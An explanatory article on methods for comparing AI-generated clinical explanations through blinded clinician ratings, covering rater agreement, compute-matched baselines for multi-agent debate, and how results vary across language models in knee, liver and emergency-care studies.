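# Comparing AI-Generated Clinical Explanations by Blinded Clinician Rating

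## Clinicians as graders of AI explanations

A clinical explanation is text, sometimes with charts, that says what a patient's data mean and why an AI system reached its conclusion. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of writing to produce text word by word, now generate most of these explanations. Doctors may soon read them beside test results, so researchers want to know whether they make clinical sense. Researchers often have clinicians score explanations from several systems, ideally without knowing which system wrote each one.

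Clinicians judged AI explanations before language models began writing them, but the earlier explanations looked different. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, 75 of which worked mainly with people who had medical training. In 58 of the 82, the explanation showed feature importance, which is how much each input, such as a laboratory value or a region of a scan, counted towards the prediction. Unlike these displays, a prose explanation contains an argument, which a clinician can find poor even when the conclusion is right.

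This example is paraphrased from *A Discordance-Aware Multimodal Framework with Multi-Agent Clinical Reasoning* (Ahadian, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Imaging shows considerable damage in a knee joint, but the patient reports less pain than that damage would predict. The knee is therefore labeled "structure-dominant", and its care should put monitoring, weight management and joint-protective exercise ahead of stronger pain treatment. A rheumatologist could accept the imaging and pain data and still object to the step from low pain to the label, or from the label to the advice. Such objections concern interpretive quality, which is how well an explanation makes clinical sense of the evidence, as distinct from whether its final answer is right.

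### Why an exam score cannot grade an explanation

Developers often cite medical exam results as evidence of a model's clinical ability. A multiple-choice score depends only on which options the model picked, so the model can get a point for a correct answer even when its reasoning is wrong.

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, measured how often models answer correctly but give unsound reasons. They gave four fairly small open models the Spanish examination that allocates specialty training posts. Under the official scoring rules, the three larger models would have ranked among roughly the first 600 to 3,000 candidates, with almost every specialty still open to them. The researchers then asked each model for a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting every option, on 108 questions for which physicians had published commentaries.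 Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers came with an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option.

One question described an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease and new digital clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips. The model MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer, but it dismissed pulmonary fibrosis because fibrosis supposedly does not usually occur with clubbing. Fibrosis is in fact a classic cause of clubbing, and the physician's commentary ruled it out because it would not produce clubbing so suddenly. The model earned full marks even though its explanation would have taught a student something false.

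The percentages are less reliable than the example because an LLM judge (a language model that grades text in place of a human rater) compared the models' reasons with the physicians' commentaries, and no physician checked its grades. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that it marked a sound reason as wrong where an option was worded negatively, an error that inflates every model's rate of flawed reasoning. Models of this size are also much less capable than the strongest current ones. But the models' own confidence was no lower on the badly reasoned answers, so a hospital could not have used it to filter them out.

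*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes a human equivalent, a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams but misdiagnoses a patient whose heart tracing pointed to the real cause.

Asking for an explanation can also change a model's answer. On the same 108 questions, Gemma-3-27B got 77% right when it only had to name an option and 62% when it had to give a reason for each one. The other three models lost 4 or 5 points. An answer-only exam score therefore doesn't measure how accurate a model is when it also writes explanations for a doctor to read.

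Format matters with larger commercial products too. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 real patient cases to seven public AI products and had physicians grade the responses. On the multiple-choice cases, a product that picked the right option still failed if it got there through a misread image or flawed working. Six clinical scenarios appeared twice, once with options and once as an open question, and the verdict differed between formats in 16 of the 42 product-scenario pairs. Ten failures became passes when the options were removed, and six passes became failures. Each product was given each case in a single fresh conversation, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of those changes.

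*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading 2025 models scored 84–90% on exam-style tests and 45–69% on tests built around clinical practice. The benchmarks differ in difficulty and marking as well as format, so the gap has more than one cause. It still shows that exam scores are a poor guide to scores on practice-based tests.

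### One study from start to finish

To compare versions of a system, a team must first define what counts as a version. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools inside a larger system. The reasoning architecture is the arrangement of steps the system uses to turn evidence into an interpretation, which may be a single prompt, several specialised agents, or a debate between agents. A system configuration is one complete version of the system, including its model, prompts, tools and architecture. Changing the language model but keeping the steps creates a new configuration with the same architecture.

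A hypothetical kidney clinic uses software to explain why a patient's kidney function is falling. Configuration A sends the whole record to a language model in one prompt. Configuration B runs the same model as three agents: one reads the laboratory results, one reads the drug list, and the third combines their notes into an explanation. The clinic wants to know whether the extra steps produce better explanations.

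The team starts by choosing cases, say 40 patients. If the cases are too easy, both configurations score near the top and the raters have little basis for telling them apart. Something like this happened in *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in postpartum care, where answers to standard guideline questions generally scored high and the three experts agreed poorly on correctness and safety. Cases can also be too hard. Sharma and colleagues deliberately picked cases with a feature likely to mislead, and six of their seven products got the same multiple-choice score, 2 out of 11. The clinic needs cases that one configuration might explain well and the other badly.

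Both configurations then receive the same records, and each generates one explanation per patient, 80 in all. The team logs the model version, prompts and settings, because an unnoticed model update halfway through would ruin the comparison.

Blinding means hiding from raters which system produced a text, or whether a human or an AI did. In *Can large language models be trusted?* (2026), a study of answers about perinatal depression, an independent third party removed identifying information from the outputs. The two clinicians who scored them did not know the model, the prompt variation, the settings, or whether the model had used a search tool. Raters may still recognise a model by its style. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (2026), two raters saw the responses in random order with the models' identities concealed. The researchers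 acknowledged that some models may have a recognisable manner, but thought the volume of 6,600 responses made recognition difficult. Recognition may be easier in the kidney clinic's comparison, because it has only 80 explanations and Configuration B's may all fall into the same three parts.

Three kidney specialists now score every explanation independently, which yields 240 completed forms. They would benefit from first practising on a few explanations outside the study and discussing where their scores differ, as the experts in *Beyond accuracy* did in a calibration round before rating alone.

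Before relying on average ratings, researchers check inter-rater agreement, which is how closely clinicians' scores match when they grade the same explanation independently. One common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures agreement between two raters and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Another, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items rated. Its value depends on whether it is calculated for a single rater's score or the average of several. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (2026), five raters graded chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. The ICC for accuracy was 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the average of all five, since averaging cancels much of the variation between individual raters. The average was reliable enough to compare chatbots,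 but a single clinician's grade was considerably less reliable.

Finally, the team compares the configurations patient by patient. Both explained the same 40 cases, so if B averages 0.3 points more than A, the reason cannot be that B had easier cases. The difference could still be due to chance in which patients were chosen, or to preferences shared by the three specialists, who came from one clinic.

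### Three comparisons and the questions they answer

The kidney clinic compares two configurations of one system. Much published work makes other comparisons, and people easily apply the results to questions those comparisons cannot settle.

An AI-against-human comparison puts a machine's text beside text that a clinician wrote. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Ayers and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT's replies to questions on a Reddit forum with physicians' replies. The evaluators did not know the source of each reply. A health service can use such a study to find out whether readers rate the machine's text at least as highly as what doctors actually wrote in that setting. The ratings don't show an engineer what to change, because the two sets of replies may differ in length, tone and the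 time that went into them, as well as in the design of the AI system.

Comparing products can show a buyer which tool, as sold today, does better on cases like the buyer's own. Sharma and colleagues used the products' public interfaces, each of which bundles a language model with image processing and the vendor's own settings. They state that their results describe the deployed systems, not the underlying base models. Their best products passed 8 of the 32 cases and their worst passed 5, a difference that chance could easily produce, so even a direct comparison can fail to show which product is better. And if a product that uses several agents did outperform one that uses a single prompt, the agents might not be the reason.

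To learn whether a design change helps, researchers have to compare configurations that differ only in that change, which is why Ahadian and colleagues gave all their configurations the same numerical evidence. In the Spanish examination study, MedGemma-27B is Gemma-3-27B with additional medical training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that training. They rejected options for unsound reasons in 15% and 13% of their correct answers, so the training made no detectable difference on this measure. Qwen3-8B's rate was 38%, clearly worse than Gemma's, but it comes from another developer and is less than a third of the size, and nobody can tell from those figures which difference mattered.

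A configuration comparison only ranks versions against one another, so the best-ranked version may still write explanations that no doctor should rely on. Detecting this requires a human benchmark or a standard of acceptable care that the raters apply to each explanation.

### Who grades, and what studies report about it

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, collected 71 studies in which people graded language-model answers. They searched for work from 2016 to July 2025 and found no eligible studies from before 2023. They sorted the studies into a clinical group, where the model supports professionals, and a public health group, where it informs patients and the public. Adding up their categories gives the following totals for the graders.

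| | Clinical (26 studies) | Public health (45 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 19 | 32 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 3 | 2 |
| Clinicians together with non-clinicians | 0 | 9 |
| Non-clinicians only | 2 | 1 |
| Make-up of panel unclear | 2 | 1 |
| Panel of 1–2 | 8 | 14 |
| Panel of 3–5 | 9 | 16 |
| Panel of 6 or more | 7 | 14 |

Yang and colleagues found that 51 of the 71 studies they reviewed relied on clinicians from a single specialty, and 22 had no more than two graders. With a panel that small, one strict or generous grader can change the result. The studies also used the same word to mean different things. "Usefulness" was closer to relevance in one study and to completeness or clarity in another. Five studies did not define what they were rating. The limitation that researchers acknowledged most often was the graders' subjectivity.

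These counts describe research related to configuration studies more than configuration studies themselves. Yang and colleagues excluded 105 reports for focusing on choosing or optimising a model and 33 for focusing on technical development. A comparison of reasoning architectures could easily fall into either category. Of the 71 studies they kept, 70 tested ChatGPT.

Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies to develop the QUEST framework for human evaluation. They found that 41 studies reported blinding, 20 were unblinded, and 80 gave no information about it. Studies of clinical decision support, where a bad explanation could do the most direct harm, had a median of two evaluators and 22 samples. Five of the 142 studies used Cohen's kappa and three used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), although some used other measures of agreement.

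A newer and narrower review, *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* (Song, Makhdzir and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps. Of the 24 studies it examined, only six reported full blinding to the source or model, and ten gave a numerical measure of agreement. Yet *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI-written patient information, treats blinded raters and a calculated agreement figure as the accepted mark of a robust evaluation. Some of the 80 studies that gave no information on blinding may well have blinded their raters, but readers cannot tell which.

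## Changing the reasoning design while the evidence stays fixed

Ahadian and colleagues gave every configuration in their knee osteoarthritis study the same numerical evidence, so if clinicians prefer one configuration's explanations, better data cannot be the reason.

In knee osteoarthritis, the joint's cartilage and bone deteriorate, but the damage on a scan often does not match the patient's reported pain. The team wanted explanations that addressed this mismatch and tried several arrangements of language models to write them.

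### The numbers behind every explanation

The data came from a research cohort of 600 knees, with X-rays, MRI scans, and blood and urine tests. Conventional prediction models turned these data into the figures that the language models interpreted.

The structural progression probability is the estimated chance that the gap between the bones will narrow over the following years. Expected pain is the pain score that a model predicts from the damage to the joint. The discordance score compares that prediction with what the patient reports:

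discordance score = observed pain − expected pain

A patient who reports pain of 2 when the damage predicts 6 scores −4, which makes the case structure-dominant, like the knee in the earlier example. A patient who reports pain of 8 when the damage predicts 3 scores +5, which may point to heightened pain sensitivity or inflammation. A score near zero means pain and damage match, so the case counts as concordant.

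These figures are only moderately reliable. A prediction model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who got worse above one who did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. The model for joint narrowing reached 0.702, and the model for worsening pain only 0.611. The expected-pain figure came from a separate model, for which only 90 knees had complete data, and Ahadian and colleagues report no accuracy for it. They acknowledge that pain is hard to predict and that this makes the discordance score less precise.

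In *OA-MAP*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, later reported 0.80 for structural progression and 0.68 for pain in the same cohort. Pain was again harder to predict. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the team included knees that had worsened in both structure and pain, which the earlier models had left out.

Every configuration receives the same figures, so errors in them do not make the comparison unfair. But clinicians may still give a high rating to an explanation that interprets a wrong figure well.

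### Five ways to turn the numbers into an explanation

Configuration A0 uses no language model. It fills a template with the numbers and applies fixed rules. In A1, a single agent receives everything at once and writes both the phenotype (a label for the patient's type of disease) and the management advice.

A2 divides the work among three agents. The Structuralist interprets the imaging and the progression risk, and the Physiologist compares the patient's pain with the expected level. The Lead Consultant combines their summaries into a phenotype and a management plan.

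A3 adds a short debate, which starts when the discordance score passes a threshold or when the two specialists interpret the case differently. Each specialist must justify its interpretation with specific numbers, and the Lead Consultant then decides by preset rules. A4 keeps the debate but removes or randomises the trigger, so a debate can start whether or not the patient's pain matches the damage.

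The agents differed only in their instructions. All of them ran on GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, so another model might produce a different ranking. Clinicians saw each explanation with the numbers, without knowing which configuration had written it. They recorded whether they found it clinically acceptable and rated its quality.

| Configuration | Approval rate | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
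| A0: template | not rated | not rated |
| A1: single agent | 0.78 | 3.9 |
| A2: specialist agents | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| A3: specialists with triggered debate | 0.88 | 4.4 |
| A4: debate with trigger removed or randomised | 0.82 | 4.0 |

A0 has no ratings because Ahadian and colleagues considered its output to be numbers without a narrative. But a template can also produce readable sentences, and without ratings for one, nobody can tell whether the language models improved on fixed rules.

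### What each difference isolates

The difference between A1 and A2 should show the effect of dividing the work among specialists. From A1 to A2, approval rose by 6 percentage points and quality by 0.3. Adding the triggered debate in A3 raised approval by another 4 points and quality by another 0.2. Comparing A3 with A4 tests whether the debate has to take place on the right patients. Approval was 6 points higher in A3 than in A4, and quality was 0.4 higher.

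A4 also scored below A2, by 2 points and 0.2, despite the additional dialogue, so extra dialogue alone doesn't seem to explain A3's lead. Debate might even do harm when a patient's pain already matches the damage, because agents told to argue can introduce a conflict that isn't there.

Another possibility is that A4 had less evidence than A3. Ahadian and colleagues describe its trigger signal as "removed or randomized", and those are different controls. If the agents could no longer see the discordance score, the evidence was not fixed. If only the timing changed, A4 may still have held more or fewer debates than A3. A cleaner control would shuffle A3's triggers among the patients. If A3 debated 10 of 40 patients, A4 would debate 10 chosen at random, and its agents would see all the same numbers as A3's.

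A3 and A2 differ only for patients who trigger a debate, so the number of debates also matters for A3's lead. If a quarter of patients did, their average quality rating would have to rise by 0.8 to raise the overall average by 0.2. If their ratings had started at A2's average of 4.2, they would have to reach a perfect 5. Ahadian and colleagues report neither the number of debates nor separate ratings for discordant patients, for whom the debate should help most.

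They did find that A1 and A2 could assign different phenotypes to the same patient from identical numbers, and they take this as a sign that the architecture changes the interpretation. It may well do so, but a language model can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. The team would need to run A1 repeatedly on each patient to see how often its label changes when the architecture stays the same. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), another fixed-evidence study, includes such a check. One of its procedures queries the same model five times and changes only the order of the passages.

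Ahadian and colleagues call their results preliminary and list completing the blinded comparison as future work. They do not report how many clinicians took part, how many cases those clinicians rated or how closely their ratings agreed. If each approval rate came from 50 judgements, for example, A3 would have 44 approvals and A2 would have 42, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

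Under the protocol, clinicians also assess completeness, internal consistency, clinical accuracy and readability, but the results contain only a single quality score, so A3's lead could be due to readability alone.

### A pain-free knee labelled "Concordant Severe"

Knee 9075900, one of the paper's three sample cases, has a structural progression probability of 0.91, expected pain of 0.07 and a discordance score of −0.07. Observed pain is expected pain plus the discordance score, so the patient reported no pain, yet the phenotype is "Concordant Severe".

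The label "Concordant Severe" seems to follow from the numbers for knee 9075900. The discordance score of −0.07 is close to zero, which makes the case concordant, and the progression probability of 0.91 is high, which presumably makes it severe. But a doctor who reads the label would probably picture a badly damaged knee with pain to match, and this patient has no pain. Another sample case with the same label has a progression probability of 0.79 and a pain score of 4, so that patient may need pain treatment now. "Severe" also may not describe the joint itself well, because the probability concerns future narrowing and is a poor guide to how much damage is already there.

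The model's pain prediction was also oddly low for a knee at such high risk. Ahadian and colleagues give marked structural progression with comparatively mild symptoms as an example of discordance. This knee seems to fit that description, but no mismatch appeared because the model predicted almost no pain.

In all three sample cases the prediction falls within 0.07 of the reported score: 4.01 for a patient who reported 4, 1.02 for one who reported 1, and 0.07 for this one. This precision is surprising because pain is so hard to predict. The team may have picked cases that fitted unusually well. Or the model may have been trained on these same patients' pain scores, in which case its predictions would stay close to reported pain and hide the discordance the system is supposed to find. Ahadian and colleagues describe testing their progression models on knees held out from training, but mention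 no such test for the expected-pain model.

A clinician should disregard the label and consider the facts behind it. The patient has no pain, and the model ranks the knee as likely to lose joint space. Two-thirds of the knees in this cohort had worsened in some way, so the 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance for an ordinary clinic patient. It is a reason to look at the X-ray and consider the preventive care advised for structure-dominant knees, but not to start pain treatment. The clinician should also ask about painkillers, which could explain the pain score of zero and which the discordance score does not account for.

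Ranking A1 to A4 would not reveal this problem, because all four receive the same expected-pain figure. All three sample cases are also concordant, so the paper never shows the numbers for a real patient of the kind the debate is meant to help with.

### What changed along with the design

Ahadian and colleagues state that differences between configurations "arise solely from the reasoning architecture". The configurations used the same numbers, but they probably differed in other ways. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) write that when researchers replace one agent with several, the system usually generates more text, reads longer inputs, uses different prompts and gains an agent that combines the outputs. Sometimes it also retrieves extra information.

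Most of this list applies to the knee study. A1 uses one model call, A2 uses at least three, and a debate adds more. The instructions also differ, since A3's specialists have to support their readings with numbers and its Lead Consultant has explicit rules for resolving conflicts. A1 might write better explanations if its single prompt contained the same instructions, in which case little of A3's lead over A1 would come from debate. Notes from several agents may also make the final text longer, which could affect the ratings.

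Bokov and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. In their system, agents in different specialist roles write separate opinions on a case, then review and revise a joint report for up to five rounds. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. But they also took many more model calls, so either the extra calls or the exchange between roles could explain the gain. Bokov and colleagues also compared structured with free-form reports, but they changed the instructions along with the format, and they acknowledge that this comparison measures both together.

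Blinded readers' preferences also leave unclear whether the reasoning design or a larger budget produced the better answers. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two people compared answers to 120 queries without knowing which system had written them, and preferred the multi-agent answer in 66.7% and 68.3% of cases. The multi-agent system cost about twice as much to run, and a single agent with twice the budget might have been preferred more often.

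### Giving the simpler design equal resources

On questions with one correct answer, a model often does better when researchers run it several times independently and take the most common answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared this method with debate on 23 models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single attempt by 3 to 7 percentage points on the three tests that left room for improvement. That advantage disappeared when debate was compared with nine independent attempts, which scored 2.3 points higher than debate on one test. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for three model families with equal amounts of reasoning text.

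Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found the same pattern when re-examining nine published studies. A multi-agent system had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it no longer did better when the single model also got repeated attempts. The nine studies are not a random sample, since six were themselves sceptical audits.

*PACE* also sets a rule for such comparisons. To show that communication between agents helps, researchers need a baseline without communication that uses at least as many resources. To show that it does not help, they need one that does as well with no more resources. A1 used fewer calls than A3, so by this rule A3's higher ratings cannot establish that communication helped.

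Matching the number of calls is not quite enough, because agents in a debate also read one another's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate costs as much as this many independent attempts:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the reply's share of the total text in one attempt, including the prompt. Three agents over two rounds make six calls. If the prompt and reply are equally long, r is 0.5 and the formula gives 6 + 3 = 9, so a fair baseline gets nine attempts.

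Clinical explanations need a different baseline because no two are worded alike, which rules out a majority vote. For open-ended text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends generating several independent drafts, then using one further call to produce a final version from all of them. In the knee study, A1 would write several drafts from the full evidence and a last call would merge them, with the whole process using as much text as A3. If clinicians still preferred A3, more of that preference could be attributed to the specialist roles and the debate.

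In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, all procedures received the same evidence on 300 claims. A single call to a small model gave the right verdict on 186, and a vote over five calls raised that to 196. The team also built a multi-role procedure, in which two agents propose quotations for and against a claim and a third checks them. Using this procedure's verdict when it reached one, and the single call's otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts, about the same improvement as the vote at a similar cost.

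Debate sometimes beats majority voting when both use the same number of model calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), a non-medical study of inferring attributes that are only implicit in the input, debate reached 87.9% accuracy and majority voting reached 86.7%, with ten calls each. Debate still required the model to process more text. All these studies score final answers, but debate could improve an explanation without changing the answer.

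In theory, agents that share the same evidence should gain little from discussion, because their messages derive from information each agent already has and cannot add anything new about the patient. Discussion can still help, because language models often fail to make full use of a prompt the first time. A1 already receives every number, so the specialists in A2 and A3 can only improve on how A1 uses those numbers.

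Dividing the evidence among agents can lose information. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents each saw part of the evidence and then debated. They chose correctly 18% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options, while a single call with all the evidence was right 93% of the time. The model was small, and a stronger one might combine the pieces better. Chen and colleagues add that agents with different roles but the same model and information may not reason independently, so a clinician should not treat agreement between the Structuralist and the Physiologist as two independent opinions.

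### Real and sham debates

A sham debate keeps the steps of a debate but removes the part that supposedly makes it work. A4 is a sham only in its timing, because the agents still read and answer one another's arguments. Researchers have to replace those arguments with something else to find out whether they matter.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) did this with teams of ten identical small models that answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the real debate, each model read the others' solutions before revising. In one control, it read solutions to unrelated problems, and in another, it saw only its own previous answer. The results below are from their largest experiment, which used difficult arithmetic problems.

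| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 25.6% |
| Real debate | 58.8% |
| Revision after reading unrelated solutions | 63.2% |
| Revision alone | 61.0% |

Accuracy more than doubled with debate, but the rows after the first two show that the whole gain was available without any exchange about the problem, and revision alone used less than a third as much text. With only the first two rows, readers would have credited the gain to debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that unrelated solutions might still teach useful arithmetic steps, but revision alone had no such help. Their agents had no specialist roles, and such roles might make a real exchange more useful.

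Revision alone would also be a better sham for the knee study than having agents read arguments about another patient, because that patient's numbers could end up in the explanation and clinicians would reject it for that reason. The Structuralist and the Physiologist could each reread their own notes for as many rounds as the A3 debate has, with the same instruction to justify their readings.

The team could also record each phenotype before and after a debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied debates on opinion questions and found that agents ended with the option they started with in over 90% of comparisons, however much disagreement they expressed. If A3's phenotypes rarely change either, its higher ratings must come from how it presents its conclusions.

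Such a record would also help test the trigger. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate only slightly beat voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. A trigger is valuable if it selects the cases where debate improves the result, and a discordance threshold may or may not do that.

### Matching length and wording

Clinicians may favour longer answers. In *MedArena* (2026), where clinicians chose between answers from different models, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. After the analysis accounted for other features of style, bold text and lists still predicted preference, but length did not. LLM judges also tend to reward length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a 0.59 increase in its rubric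 score on one set of questions.

One remedy is to give every configuration the same word limit and layout. Another is to adjust the scores afterwards. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates how scores change when models write more or less, then lowers the scores of answers longer than a reference length and raises those of shorter ones. But a text may be longer because it mentions a relevant finding that the others missed, and the adjustment then penalises a real strength. A word limit seems better for explanations that busy doctors will read, since each configuration then has to select what matters most.

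The prompts should also share as much text as possible. Definitions, decision rules, required content and style instructions can be identical in A1 and A3, so that only the roles and the order of steps differ.

### Equal calls in a liver ultrasound study

In *SMILE*, Ghafoor, Seo and colleagues (2027) studied a system that writes liver ultrasound reports in four model calls. The first three calls go to agents with specialist training. One describes the image, another interprets it in terms of disease, and the third answers set questions about it. The fourth call compares their outputs and writes the final report. The team ran a comparison with the number of calls held equal to find out whether the specialist training mattered or whether four calls were enough.

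They therefore ran the same roles, prompts and final step with untrained agents. On a measure of word overlap with the reference report, where 1 is the maximum, the untrained version scored 0.30 and the trained version 0.72. Both versions made four calls and used almost the same amount of computation, so the number of calls cannot explain the difference.

This comparison isolates the effect of training. Both versions had several agents, so it does not show that several are better than one. To test that, Ghafoor and colleagues would have needed a single trained model with four attempts. They did strengthen a single model by training more of its parameters, and it reached 0.70 with one call, close to the full system. More discussion did not help. When the same trained specialists revised their reports after reading one another's, the system scored 0.60 and took 2.4 times the computation.

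The study also shows how much a prompt's wording can affect scores. When Ghafoor and colleagues kept the trained agents and the four calls but replaced the final step's instructions with a simpler prompt to combine the outputs, word overlap with the reference report fell from 0.72 to 0.41. A second score, for mentioning the same clinical features as the reference report, fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The original instructions required a sentence on each of three liver tissue features that were also on the scoring list, which may explain part of the drop. If one prompt can change the results this much, unmatched instructions in the knee study could easily produce a difference of a few tenths of a point.

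No clinicians rated the liver reports, and the automatic scores are a poor substitute. The second score treats "no dilation of the bile ducts" and "the bile ducts were dilated" as equally good, because both mention the bile ducts.

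## Testing the same design on several language models

Ahadian and colleagues ran all their knee configurations on a single model. To check whether a ranking holds on other models, researchers can use a crossed design, in which they run every architecture on every model.

In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series*, Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues (2026) compared a multi-agent design with a single prompt on five language models, for use in emergency medicine. Six clinical experts rated the explanations. The multi-agent design scored higher on relevance to the patient with three of the models and lower with the other two.

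### Five roles in an emergency department

The multi-agent system, called Vivaldi, explains how a patient's vital signs changed during an emergency visit. Its data come from real visits to one academic medical centre and cover heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, breathing rate and temperature, as well as the patient's complaint, history and medicines. The data do not include laboratory results.

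Suppose an elderly patient arrives with breathlessness and chest pressure. The triage agent runs ordinary code to calculate safety indicators such as average arterial pressure. It then uses a language model to adjust the warning limits to the patient's history, because a reading that is normal for most people may be low for someone with long-standing high blood pressure. The doctor agent reads the results and writes its hypotheses and a provisional plan. The consultant agent criticises the plan, names other diagnoses and requests charts that could rule them out.

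The doctor turns these requests into tasks for the coder agent, which writes and runs short programs that produce calculations and charts. The doctor then scores the charts, keeps the most useful and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, another round begins, up to a maximum of three. Finally, the synthesizer agent writes the explanation. It must keep the doctor's decisions unless it finds an obvious error.

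In the baseline, the same language model receives the patient's data in one prompt and writes the whole assessment without tools. The five models were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT 5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and MedGemma 27B. Gabrielli and colleagues classify Gemini and Claude as thinking models, which work through intermediate steps internally before answering, and the other three as non-thinking.

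The experts came mainly from emergency and internal medicine and completed 109 reviews. They judged whether each explanation was factually correct, whether the data and charts justified its conclusions, whether it was relevant to the individual patient, and whether they could trust it. "Yes" counted as 100, "partially" as 50 and "no" as 0.

### Ratings that moved in opposite directions

| Average rating (0–100) | Thinking: single prompt | Thinking: multi-agent | Non-thinking: single prompt | Non-thinking: multi-agent |
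|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 88.6 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Justification | 93.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 96.2 |
| Relevance | 95.5 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 97.4 |
| Trust | 90.9 | 83.3 | 90.7 | 93.6 |

The multi-agent design lowered all four ratings for the thinking models and raised all four for the others. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor, here the architecture, depends on another, here the type of model. Its size is the difference between the two changes. For relevance, the non-thinking models gained 10.4 points and the thinking models lost 14.5:

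interaction = 10.4 − (−14.5) = 24.9 points

A study of one model cannot show whether a design's effect depends on the model. A team testing only Claude would have concluded that the multi-agent design makes explanations less relevant, and a team testing only MedGemma would have concluded the opposite. Averaging over the models would also have been misleading, because the five changes in relevance average only +0.2 points.

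For the non-thinking models, the abstract reports gains of 6.9 points for justification and 9.7 for relevance, while the results section reports 7.3 and 10.4. The results section pools the reviews, so models with more reviews count for more. Averaging the three models' gains with equal weight gives the abstract's 6.9 for justification, but 9.8 rather than 9.7 for relevance.

### How many reviews lie behind each average

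Gabrielli and colleagues do not report how many reviews each model received, but the counts can be worked out from their percentages. GPT 5.2's single-prompt ratings were 85.7 and 92.9, which are 6 and 6.5 out of 7. The smallest review counts that fit every model's percentages add up to exactly 109. The review counts and standard errors below are new calculations from the published figures, not results from the paper.

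| Model | Reviews (single prompt / multi-agent) | Factuality | Justification | Relevance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 / 11 | −7.1 | −12.6 | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 13 / 10 | −3.5 | −7.3 | −11.2 | −7.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 7 / 13 | −1.1 | +3.3 | +7.1 | +2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 / 13 | +10.0 | +6.2 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 10 / 13 | +3.5 | +11.2 | +11.2 | +5.0 |

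The last four columns show the change in points from the single prompt to the multi-agent design. With so few reviews, one rating changes the averages a lot. If one expert had changed a relevance rating of GPT 5.2's single-prompt explanations from "yes" to "partially", the model's average would have dropped by 7.1 points, as much as it gained from the multi-agent design.

The published standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings spread, also make it possible to recover the relevance ratings themselves.

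| Relevance ratings | Yes | Partially | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, single prompt (22 reviews) | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Thinking, multi-agent (21 reviews) | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Non-thinking, single prompt (27 reviews) | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, multi-agent (39 reviews) | 37 | 2 | 0 |

The 14.5-point drop for thinking models therefore comes from seven reviews below "yes" instead of two. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance would produce in such a difference, is

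√(14.7²/22 + 29.5²/21) ≈ 7.2 points

where 14.7 and 29.5 are the standard deviations. The drop is about twice its standard error, so the evidence that the multi-agent design hurts thinking models is borderline. The 10.4-point gain for the other models has a standard error of 4.7 and is only slightly more secure.

The evidence that the design affects the two groups differently (the interaction) is stronger than the evidence for either change on its own. The interaction is 24.9 points, with a standard error of √(7.2² + 4.7²), or about 8.5 points. That puts it nearly three standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 42 points. These figures are for relevance, the criterion with the largest effect. The same calculation puts the interaction about two standard errors from zero for justification and only about one for factuality and trust.

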